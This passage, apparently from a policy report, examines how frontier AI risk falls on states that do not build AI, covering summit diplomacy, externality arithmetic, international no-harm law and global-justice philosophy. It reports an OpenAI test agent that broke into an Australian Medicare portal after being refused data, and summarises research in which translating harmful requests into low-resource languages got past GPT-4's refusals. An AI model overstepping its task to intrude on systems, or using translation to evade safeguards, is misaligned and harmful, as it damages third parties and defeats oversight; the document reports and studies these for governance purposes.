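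India hosted the New Delhi summit as a bridge between the American-Chinese rivalry and the rest of the world. Dozens of countries and international organisations endorsed its non-binding declaration, and frontier companies made voluntary commitments to study AI's effects. A columnist in Mint calls the result a deadlock, arguing that the leading powers will not restrain themselves, companies will not slow down, and everyone else signs empty statements for fear of missing out. The columnist adds that American technology giants were expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, which gives them a strong incentive to seek a return and makes the White House reluctant to adopt rules that might slow them.

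This history complicates the claim that rivalry crowds out risk, fairness and participation together. As the race intensified, safety disappeared from the summits' titles, but development received more attention and the series moved to a host in the Global South. Governments that care mostly about access to AI could reasonably see New Delhi as an improvement on Bletchley, while those that fear a loss of control would see it as a retreat. The greater number of signatures would do little to reassure the latter, since the text imposes no obligations.

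### What other governments asked for

The same division appeared during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments other than China and the Western AI powers.

Several leaders wanted a part in making the rules. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, called for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules for AI, since the technology will affect them all. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that Africa must have a stake in the rules and linked this to the continent's critical minerals.

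Access to AI was at least as prominent. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, while Congo backed a proposed fund to build capacity in poorer countries. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the technology's basic benefits. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and promised to work with the Global South on AI. Japan pointed to existing rules, particularly the Hiroshima AI Process, through which it and other governments drew up principles and a code of conduct for generative AI.

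Some speakers resisted the emphasis on danger. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said that his country refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also improve healthcare, farming and schools. Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preemptively. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which he meant letting a few countries or companies control who gets the technology.

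Dar gave his warning at a Security Council briefing on AI and international security, not in the General Assembly's general debate, where all 193 UN members can speak. The Council has fifteen members, five of which hold a permanent seat and a veto. Pakistan had an elected seat in 2026, but most of the governments that share its concern had no seat. A security framing can therefore reduce the number of states with a vote on an issue, even within the UN, by moving it to a smaller body.

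In the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote, Nigeria and Argentina seem to worry more that fear of AI's risks will hold them back than that governments will neglect those risks. This counts against the view that the leading powers ignore dangers everyone else wants to discuss. However, Jahangir and Hendrix chose striking passages from longer speeches, so their selection cannot show how common each view is.

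Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, gave a longer history of this disagreement in her interview with Goldberg. Early UN discussions treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, and Western governments and civil society groups pressed for attention to privacy, surveillance and bias. Many developing countries wanted to discuss development instead. They were recovering from the financial crisis of 2007–08 and then from the COVID-19 pandemic, and saw AI as a tool that could make up for lost progress.

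Dwan also worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN principles on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. During the negotiations, some developing countries asked whether "safety" was a way of preventing access. They suspected another arrangement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being and other members promise never to acquire any. Dwan believes governments have since moved closer to agreeing that safety and risk management are needed, but she describes this as very recent.

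Her account suggests that the security framing did not create the distrust, because developing countries were already suspicious when the subject was safety and the UN negotiation was open to all of them. American talk of winning may well confirm the suspicion, since other governments can infer from it that the United States intends to keep its advantage. But dropping that talk would not remove their concern about access, which is as much about who has the technology as about how anyone describes it.

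### Framing or capability?

Perhaps other states are missing because they don't build frontier models. On this view, Washington talks to Beijing about AI incidents because China builds such models, just as it talks to oil producers about oil, and less security-focused language wouldn't bring other states in. The concentration of AI computing power in the two countries supports this view. So does the way an incident channel works, because a government can report a model's misbehaviour only if it hears about it, and the developers are usually the first to know.

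China's conduct also supports the view that framing does not decide who takes part. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi spoke at the September summit of a shared responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi has also urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. Yet both governments accepted the same two-party arrangement. If framing decided who takes part, China should at least have asked for a wider one. China's universal language may be only rhetoric, and its government may privately reason much as the American one does, in which case the comparison is weaker evidence.

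Differences in AI capability explain which states can send warnings better than they explain which states receive them. Kenya has no frontier developer whose failures it could report, but it has hospitals, banks and government networks that a foreign developer's AI agent could break into. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, is a precedent for warning such countries. It requires a state to notify any country that could be physically affected by a serious release of radiation, including countries with no reactors.

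The two superpowers accepted that duty during the Cold War, so wider notification is possible even when states are rivals and few of them have an advanced technology. The parallel is imperfect because many more countries had nuclear reactors in 1986 than have frontier AI developers now, and radiation from Chernobyl had already reached much of Europe before governments agreed to anything. Still, rival governments that warn only each other about AI are choosing to do so. Rivalry is a plausible reason, because governments that think mainly about their rival will design a channel to prevent misunderstandings with that rival.

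Security language has also drawn other states in. In September 2026 twenty-two leaders, from countries as different as Germany, Kenya and Kazakhstan, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that cited the Hugging Face breach. They described a danger to everyone and asked for common standards. This is consistent with the claim that security framing pushes other states off the agenda if "security" means rivalry between states, but it contradicts the broader claim that all talk of security drives them away.

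Rivalry gives the leading powers a reason to court other states. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). It has also been winning friends abroad with open-source models, which anyone can download, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. The Tribune argues that competition for markets gives countries like India leverage, which they should use to influence the definition of an "incident" before the two powers settle it between themselves.

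Leading powers give this attention to states that are useful as customers, suppliers or supporters, and those with large markets or scarce minerals have the most to offer. A leading power can sign a partnership with a country and still have no procedure for telling it when an AI model has broken into its hospitals' computer systems. Rivalry may therefore lead the powers to talk to more governments without making them much safer.

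### How one could measure the effect

Prominent events can illustrate the claim but cannot show how large the effect is. Jahangir and Hendrix gathered quotations, the articles in The Tribune and Mint argue a case, and the news reports record what officials chose to say in public. None of these sources measures whether rivalry reduces attention to other states. A content analysis could measure this by applying fixed categories to a large set of policy documents. Researchers would score how far each text presents AI as a contest or as a threat to the home state. They would give separate scores for its treatment of harm abroad, fairness and other states' participation, since evidence from the summits suggests that attention to these three topics does not rise and fall together.

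Following one government through a change of framing would be a better test than comparing countries. The United States has both the most computing power and some of the strongest language about winning, so a correlation across countries could reflect either. Britain's institute is a good candidate because it changed its name and stated purpose in February 2025, while Britain's place in AI development stayed roughly the same. If its publications mentioned foreign populations and partners in the Global South less often after the change, and those of similar institutes in Japan and Canada did not, that would be fairly strong evidence that the security framing pushes other states off the agenda. This design would still miss classified documents, where the security framing is probably strongest, so a small effect in public texts would not rule out a larger one in classified texts.

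## How AI risk is distributed across borders

How much a government's AI policy harms other countries depends on where a risk originates, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and who can respond. These factors often don't go together, so a country can do well on one and badly on the rest. The harm also need not match what the government says, since it can praise cooperation while its companies put other countries in danger, or leave those countries out of its speeches without harming them.

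### Origin, exposure, vulnerability and response

A risk originates wherever someone makes the decisions that create it, which for the most dangerous capabilities is usually a laboratory in the United States or China. But in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that risks also arise away from the frontier. A health ministry creates a risk when it installs a chatbot without checking its advice in the local language.

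One incident can also have several origins. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports a security firm's claim that criminals used American and Chinese models against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Nobody has independently confirmed this for all the alleged targets, and the figure is the number of institutions targeted, not the number breached. If the claim is right, both the criminals and the developers whose safeguards failed contributed to the danger.

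Exposure is the possibility that a harm reaches a given population, and it varies with the kind of harm. An engineered virus could reach Malawi as easily as Germany, whereas a rogue agent can do little to a clinic that keeps its records on paper. Countries lose that protection as they go online. In June 2026 Barbados launched an instant payment system linking six commercial banks, three credit unions and the stock exchange, according to Writeups 24's *Barbados becomes 1st Caribbean country to launch instant digital payment system* (2026). The system helps shopkeepers, but an intruder could now disrupt more of the economy at once. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, points out that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into public services with no say over how companies design or release it (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity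 and accountability?*).

Vulnerability is how much damage a harmful event does when it occurs. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) expect risks to fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. Their example is a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which cost the country around 2.4% of its yearly GDP. The same share of American GDP would be roughly $700 billion. The attack shows how much damage ordinary criminals can do to a small state, even without relying on frontier AI.

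Response capacity is the ability to detect a harm, contain it and recover. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Since the World Bank counts roughly 85 high-income and 25 low-income countries, that is about six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries. These counts don't measure the teams' skill, but a country without a team has nobody assigned to respond to incidents. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel warned that poorer nations might be unable even to inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

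### How much of the loss the leading powers bear

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who chose to create it. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. The owner considers the price of coal and labour, but not the damage to the neighbours' lungs. If the owner had to pay for that damage too, he or she might install a filter or produce less.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI race adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units, spread evenly across the world's people. The added expected loss is 1% of 100, or 1 unit. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, bears about 0.04 of that unit, and China bears about 0.17. Together, the two leading AI powers bear about 0.21.

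A self-interested government with 4% of the world's population would race for any gain above 0.04 units, even though the world would lose 1 unit, 25 times as much. A deal with China would improve matters, because each government would then have to take the other's loss into account. But if racing were worth 0.3 units to the two countries together, they would still do better by agreeing to continue, since their combined loss would be only 0.21. Everyone else would lose 0.79 and gain nothing. A deal to stop racing would protect people everywhere, but bargaining with each other gives the two governments no reason to count the 79% of the loss that falls on other countries.

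The result depends on how the loss is divided:

| Assumption | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss per person | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Twice the loss per person outside the two powers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Loss in proportion to national income | about 0.26 | about 0.17 | about 0.57 |

The second row allows for greater vulnerability outside the leading powers. This is a guess about the average, and Switzerland, for example, would probably cope better than many American states. The third row would suit a catastrophe that mainly destroyed wealth, and it doubles the leading powers' share. It also reduces Malawi's share to almost nothing, because Malawi has about 0.3% of the world's people but only around 0.01% of its income. Measuring the loss in money therefore gives the leading powers more reason for restraint but gives very little weight to the poorest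 people's losses.

The calculation also leaves out benefits to other states. If faster development brought cheap medical advice or better hurricane forecasts to countries that had no part in the race, these external benefits could exceed the external cost. Nigeria's vice-president made roughly this argument when he defended AI's promise for healthcare and farming at the UN. But the calculation should count only the benefits that racing adds over a slower, more careful programme, which would eventually bring most of the same benefits.

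Extinction poses a harder problem for the argument. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, it makes little sense to say that the United States bears only 4% of the loss. As Sears pointed out, no state can survive the end of humanity. One percentage point of extinction risk is as bad for each American as for each Malawian. On this view, leading powers that understood their own interests would have a very strong reason to avoid that risk, even if they cared only about their own citizens.

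A state may still race despite the added risk of extinction. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that considers domination by its rival half as bad as extinction would accept an extra percentage point of extinction risk if racing cut the chance of domination by more than two points. A third country would bear the same added risk, often without that benefit.

Governments may also disagree about the probability of extinction, as researchers do, and a state that expects to lead in AI has an incentive to believe the lower estimates. Other states have their own biases, but they are not in a position to impose the resulting risks on others. Many AI risks also fall well short of extinction. The leading powers would survive a pandemic that killed 2% of humanity or a wave of attacks on hospitals, so the externality calculation applies to those cases unchanged.

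### An American agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a government website in Australia. The origin and exposure of the breach, and the response to it, are unusually well documented because the Australian parliament obtained almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on them.

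As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. According to Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

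The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, read parts of program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and an Australian government review later found that no sensitive personal data had been accessed, as Biometric Update reports. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia was more serious. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI started searching its old test and training runs for misbehaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

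On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian government took nine days after the email arrived to inform the prime minister's office.

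The government also considered keeping the matter quiet. Information Age reports that staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before ministers were ready, and that the agency's head of information security planned to seek an agreement that nothing would be published without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He had already complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

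Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that act in ways their users did not intend. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that day, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

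Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and whether its laws suit them. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting law would help with the 29 days after OpenAI identified the breach, but less with the eight weeks before that, when the company apparently did not know what its agent had done.

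Part of the vulnerability originated in Australia. The portal was an old system with a flaw that criminals could have found, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better protected site. But Australia was exposed because an American company ran a test for its own purposes, and only OpenAI had the records needed to trace it.

### If the victim had been a bank in Barbados

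If a poor country with no incident response team had learned of the breach from the same email, it could still have done the most useful thing, which was to switch the portal off. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and a neighbouring country or a private security firm might have helped with repairs.

A government without Australia's resources would have had more trouble checking what OpenAI said. Services Australia could bring in testers to confirm the flaw, search its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, and call on an intelligence agency. Without such help, a government would have to take the developer's word that nobody's medical records had been seen. It would probably also have less influence over the company. Albanese could raise the matter directly with Altman, and a senior executive travelled to Australia to answer to legislators.

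At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. Mottley answered yes, and said the power to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

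Making AI companies pay for the damage they cause would shift part of the external cost back to them. The simplest form is strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. A Barbadian bank would then not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory in California. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, warns that strict liability might not work, and that it could discourage open-source AI and push developers to compete with their own customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents.

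The bank would also have to find a court with authority over the company and then collect the money abroad. Liability cannot cover the damage from a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion would lose no more from causing $50 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion.

A kill switch would help Barbados with AI models it had bought. If a system that handled customs payments began to misbehave, the government could end its access without the seller's permission. This would be harder in practice if officials had come to depend on the system, because they would need another way to collect the payments. A kill switch would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because Australia had not bought the agent involved. OpenAI was running it in an internal test, and it reached the portal over the internet.

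Small states also have less bargaining power. In a video message to the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed requiring companies to accept a set of safety principles before selling in a market. A company would be reluctant to give up sales in France, but it could easily do without sales in Barbados. Small states would do better to ask together for the same contract terms.

### Safeguards that work less well in some languages

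Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of that training is in English. The refusals do not carry over fully to low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. Researchers commonly classify Javanese as low-resource, for example, although tens of millions of people speak it.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach compared the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, across languages. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from a standard test set into twelve languages, translated GPT-4's answers back into English, and judged whether it had helped. GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) succeeded at least once with 79% of them, compared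 with about 11% for four high-resource languages, including Mandarin and Arabic.

That experiment imitated a deliberate attack. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) also examined what happens to ordinary users. Native speakers translated 315 unsafe English questions into nine languages, and the researchers put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4 without trying to bypass the safeguards. Both models produced harmful content about three times as often in low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource ones.

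Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages are a poor guide to what users would encounter today. More recent evidence supports a weaker conclusion. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with participants from Kenya, Japan, Britain and other countries. The participants tested two freely downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards varied in strength by both language and type of harm. The AI systems that graded the answers also varied in reliability when compared with human reviewers, so a country cannot leave the checking entirely to another model.

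UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, published by the UN's scientific panel on AI in November 2026, reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and finds that safety protections are easier to bypass in some low-resource languages. allAfrica adds that the problem extends from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that native speakers help create test sets, so that governments can see how a model behaves in their own languages and circumstances. Such testing costs far less than training a frontier model, and a small state is better placed to do it than a laboratory in San Francisco.

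A Swahili speaker who asks an innocent question is more likely to get a dangerous answer than an English speaker using the same product. A criminal in London can also exploit the weaker safeguards in Swahili by using a translation program. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to strengthen safeguards against deliberate attacks, but they have less commercial reason to improve everyday answers in languages whose speakers bring in little revenue.

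### The duty not to cause harm abroad

International law has an old rule for dangers that cross borders. In the early twentieth century, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In its final award of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if clear and convincing evidence established the injury. The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions to prevent future damage.

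The *Trail Smelter* case became the foundation of the no-harm rule. Canada was responsible for the damage even though a private company owned the smelter. That makes the case a natural precedent for AI, where private companies also create most of the risk.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rule in more detail in its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. "Risk" includes both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. The home state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must require authorisation for the activity, assess its effects, notify states likely to be affected and consult them about prevention. If the states cannot agree, the home state may go ahead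 but must take the others' interests into account.

The standard is due diligence. A state breaks the rule if it fails to take the care one could reasonably expect of a government in its position, not merely because harm occurs. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state owes. For frontier AI, due diligence might mean testing before release, secure storage of model weights and a requirement that companies report when an agent escapes its limits. After the Hugging Face attack, the American government could hardly claim that such escapes were unforeseeable.

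The 2001 articles apply only to harm through "physical consequences". An AI-assisted virus would clearly qualify, and so perhaps would an attack that shut down a hospital's ventilators, but the theft of files from a health portal probably would not. The harm must also be significant. The Medicare breach would most likely meet neither requirement, although it is one of the clearest cases so far of an AI agent crossing a border. Separate rules on sovereignty might cover some intrusions, but states disagree about how those rules apply online. The United States and Britain have said they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

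Causation is harder to show for AI harm than it was in the Trail Smelter case, where investigators could trace the smoke to its source. An AI disaster might involve an American model, a server in a third country, a criminal in a fourth and careless security by the victim. It is harder still to show that an AI race raised the probability of a disaster that has not happened. Climate law offers some encouragement. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate system, and that the involvement of many states does not by itself excuse any of them. But climate scientists have measured emissions for decades, and nobody has a comparable record of each state's contribution to AI risk.

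There is also no agreed standard of care. A court judging a chemical plant could compare it with thousands of others, but AI developers still disagree about which tests are adequate. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. The state must still share as much as it can in good faith, but a government that regarded frontier AI as a strategic asset would be especially tempted to use the exception.

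The articles are not a treaty, and enforcement usually depends on consent. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Barbados could not force either into court. It could invoke the no-harm rule in a diplomatic protest or at the UN General Assembly, and ask the Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu did on climate change. The Trail arbitration went ahead because Canada agreed to it, and the tribunal could award money for damaged crops. For a catastrophe that no payment could repair, the duties to assess, notify and consult would have to be effective before the harm occurs, when the home state still controls most of the evidence.

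## What justice requires between states that build AI and states that do not

Barbados could not force the United States or China into court over a risk from AI, but it could still have a just complaint against them. The strength of that complaint depends on what one country owes another's people. Philosophers had argued about this for decades before frontier AI existed.

A complaint about justice can concern outcomes or procedure. Outcomes are about who ends up with the benefits and burdens, such as better medicine or the damage from a cyberattack, while procedure is about who decides and whose objections count. A laboratory could give every clinic in Malawi a free diagnostic model without asking anyone there what it should do, and a fair vote among the world's governments could produce a policy that leaves most of the gains in California.

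In practice, giving states that do not build AI a say often changes the outcome. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a model that predicts tuberculosis should prioritise avoiding false alarms or missed cases. A developer has to favour one, and a health ministry with few hospital beds might choose differently from an engineer in San Francisco.

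### Does justice stop at the border?

Statists hold that the full duties of justice apply only within a state, while cosmopolitans hold that they apply between all persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He thought they would accept unequal prospects only where the inequality helped the worst-off, and he meant this rule, which he called the difference principle, for the institutions of a single society.

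In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls turned to how a liberal society should treat other societies. The parties are peoples rather than individuals, and they must keep treaties, refrain from aggression and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from governing themselves decently. Once a society can govern itself decently, richer ones have no duty to close the gap in wealth. By this standard, the United States should help Malawi if Malawi could not otherwise run decent institutions, but it need not share AI profits merely because Americans are richer.

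Thomas Nagel gave statism a different foundation in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005; Spanish version, Nagel, 2015). People do not choose the state they are born into, but it forces them to obey its laws and, because it also acts in their name, asks them to accept its decisions as partly their own. Nagel argues that this demand entitles citizens to a justification for the inequalities their state produces. A country's immigration law can transform a foreigner's life, but the country does not ask foreigners to endorse the law, so on his account it does not owe their interests equal consideration. Similarly, a decision in Washington about frontier AI could change life in Nairobi without giving Kenyans a claim to equal treatment.

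Nagel finds cosmopolitanism attractive but thinks statism is probably correct. He admits that statism is convenient for people in rich countries, though that does not make it false. But under statism, a government that asked Kenyans to accept its AI policy might owe them a full justification, while one that ignored them would owe them less, so a government could partly justify excluding people by the fact that it had excluded them. Nagel answers a similar objection about colonial rule by saying that colonial governments also claim to rule in their subjects' name. This answer does not apply to Kenyans, because the United States claims no authority over them.

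Some critics think Nagel's premises support a different conclusion from his. Harry (2005), in *Nagel's Atlas*, describes a paper in which A. J. Julius starts from the same assumptions and concludes that justice is global. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a reply to Nagel, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel think there can be duties that go beyond humanitarian aid but fall short of full equality, such as giving some weight to the interests of everyone whom an international arrangement governs.

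Cosmopolitans, as Thomas Pogge defines them, hold that individual people are the ultimate units of moral concern, that every living person has this status equally, and that everyone must respect it, whatever their nationality. Caney (2005), in *Justice Beyond Borders*, adds that these moral claims do not commit anyone to a world government, and argues that the usual reasons for distributive justice within a state also apply beyond it. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes from Pomona College, similarly calls cosmopolitanism the natural extension of nearly every major theory of justice the course covers.

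Charles Beitz used Rawls's own method to argue against him in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Beitz argued that no country deserves the oil or coal beneath it, so representatives who did not know what their own country had would agree to redistribute natural resources. More ambitiously, he argued that trade and investment already bind the world into one scheme of cooperation, to which the difference principle should apply. Brian Barry objected that the world economy is not the mutually beneficial cooperation that Rawls had in mind. Caney replies that Beitz needs only interdependence that creates benefits or burdens, so a poor country can have a claim even if the relationship makes it worse off.

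AI adds to this interdependence because some poor countries help make the models as well as use them. Anthony and colleagues report that workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review disturbing material for AI companies, often with little mental health support.

Pogge argues that people have a duty not to uphold or profit from institutions that unjustly impoverish others, and he applies this to global economic rules. He thinks more people will accept this duty than a duty to help. Caney thinks justice does not depend on shared institutions. He imagines a rich economy and a poor one that know of each other but have no contact, and he sees no reason why a person in one should be entitled to more than a person in the other with the same abilities and needs. By that reasoning, people in a country that no foreign AI model had reached would still have a claim to some of the benefits of AI.

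### A vote for everyone affected

These theories mainly concern outcomes, whereas the all-affected principle concerns procedure. It holds that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), editors Fung and Gray describe people whose interests are profoundly affected by another state's decisions but who have no democratic way to influence those decisions. A chapter in the collection argues that putting neighbours in the same electorate was once justified because they affected one another most. Since people now interact deeply with others far away, the same reasoning would extend votes across borders.

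In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that giving a vote only to those who must obey a law leaves out some of those who live with its results. A national fishing quota, for example, binds only domestic fishermen but affects foreign ones too. Goodin then asks who counts as affected. He cannot mean the people whom the decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. Barbadians may never notice an AI model that a company keeps to itself, but if the company releases it, criminals may use it to rob Barbadian banks.

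Goodin therefore includes in the electorate everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he accepts that this means one worldwide electorate voting on everything.

Goodin does not expect this to happen. Sovereign states would resist it, and people's limited sympathy for distant strangers might make it undesirable in the world as it is. As a fallback, his 2007 article proposes compensating people under international law for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote. Goodin also recognises that the people a business affects cannot all vote on its internal operations. An AI company could use that point to defend training a model as it likes, but a test that breaks into an Australian government website is not an internal operation.

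In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people should have more votes on decisions that affect them more. Under such a rule, Malawians would have little say over an American model that writes advertisements, but as much say per person as Americans over decisions that risk human extinction. They also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Small states could then save their votes for the few AI decisions that could seriously harm them.

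### The argument from imposed risk

Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm by one's own choice, whether or not the harm occurs. It is the basis of an argument that requires neither a world electorate nor equal wealth:

1. Frontier AI development imposes a real risk on people in other states.
2. Whoever imposes such a risk must justify it to those exposed, through their consent, a fair share of the benefits or a say in the decision.
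3. National security alone does not supply that justification.
4. The states that develop frontier AI therefore owe other states a share or a say.

The conclusion holds only while development continues, since a state could also meet its duty by ending the risk. Extending the argument from people to states also depends on governments passing the benefits on to their people or speaking for them, which not every government does.

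Premise 1 does not depend on loss of control alone, since the Medicare breach was a real, though slight, harm across a border. This is a reply to the objection that loss of control is speculative and that no state owes its neighbours something for every imaginable danger.

For graver dangers, the probability of disaster affects how much the state building AI owes. If the chance were one in a billion, reasonable care might be enough. But a state that gains from building AI is a poor judge of that chance, so uncertainty gives other states a good claim to see its test results, even where it gives them only a weak claim to money.

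Premise 2 is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Anyone who drives imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. If people had a right against every such risk, hardly any everyday activity would be permissible, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first treats a risk as a violation of rights only above some threshold, and the second allows people to infringe rights if they compensate those affected. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection may be fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

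Weighing total harms against total benefits would avoid paralysis, but it would permit too much. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own gain and making someone else take it. A large enough profit in California could then justify almost any danger in Malawi.

Rights-based theories can allow useful risks. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes principles that consider the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that banning highly beneficial activities because they are risky would sacrifice too much, and that a duty to compensate for any harm is an important part of a compromise.

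In traffic, many of the people whom drivers endanger also drive, voters can change the rules of the road, and insurers pay for injuries. Few of these conditions hold when frontier AI creates risks across borders. Malawi exposes Americans to no comparable danger from AI, and Malawians cannot vote on American or Chinese rules and would struggle to collect damages abroad. Premise 2 therefore needs only the claim that a serious risk running mostly in one direction requires a justification that the people exposed could accept, not a right against every risk.

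What states that do not build AI could accept depends partly on when they are asked. Contractualists believe an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. They can judge this by everyone's prospects before the action, or by what those actually harmed could say afterwards. Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second approach as viable, but concedes that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

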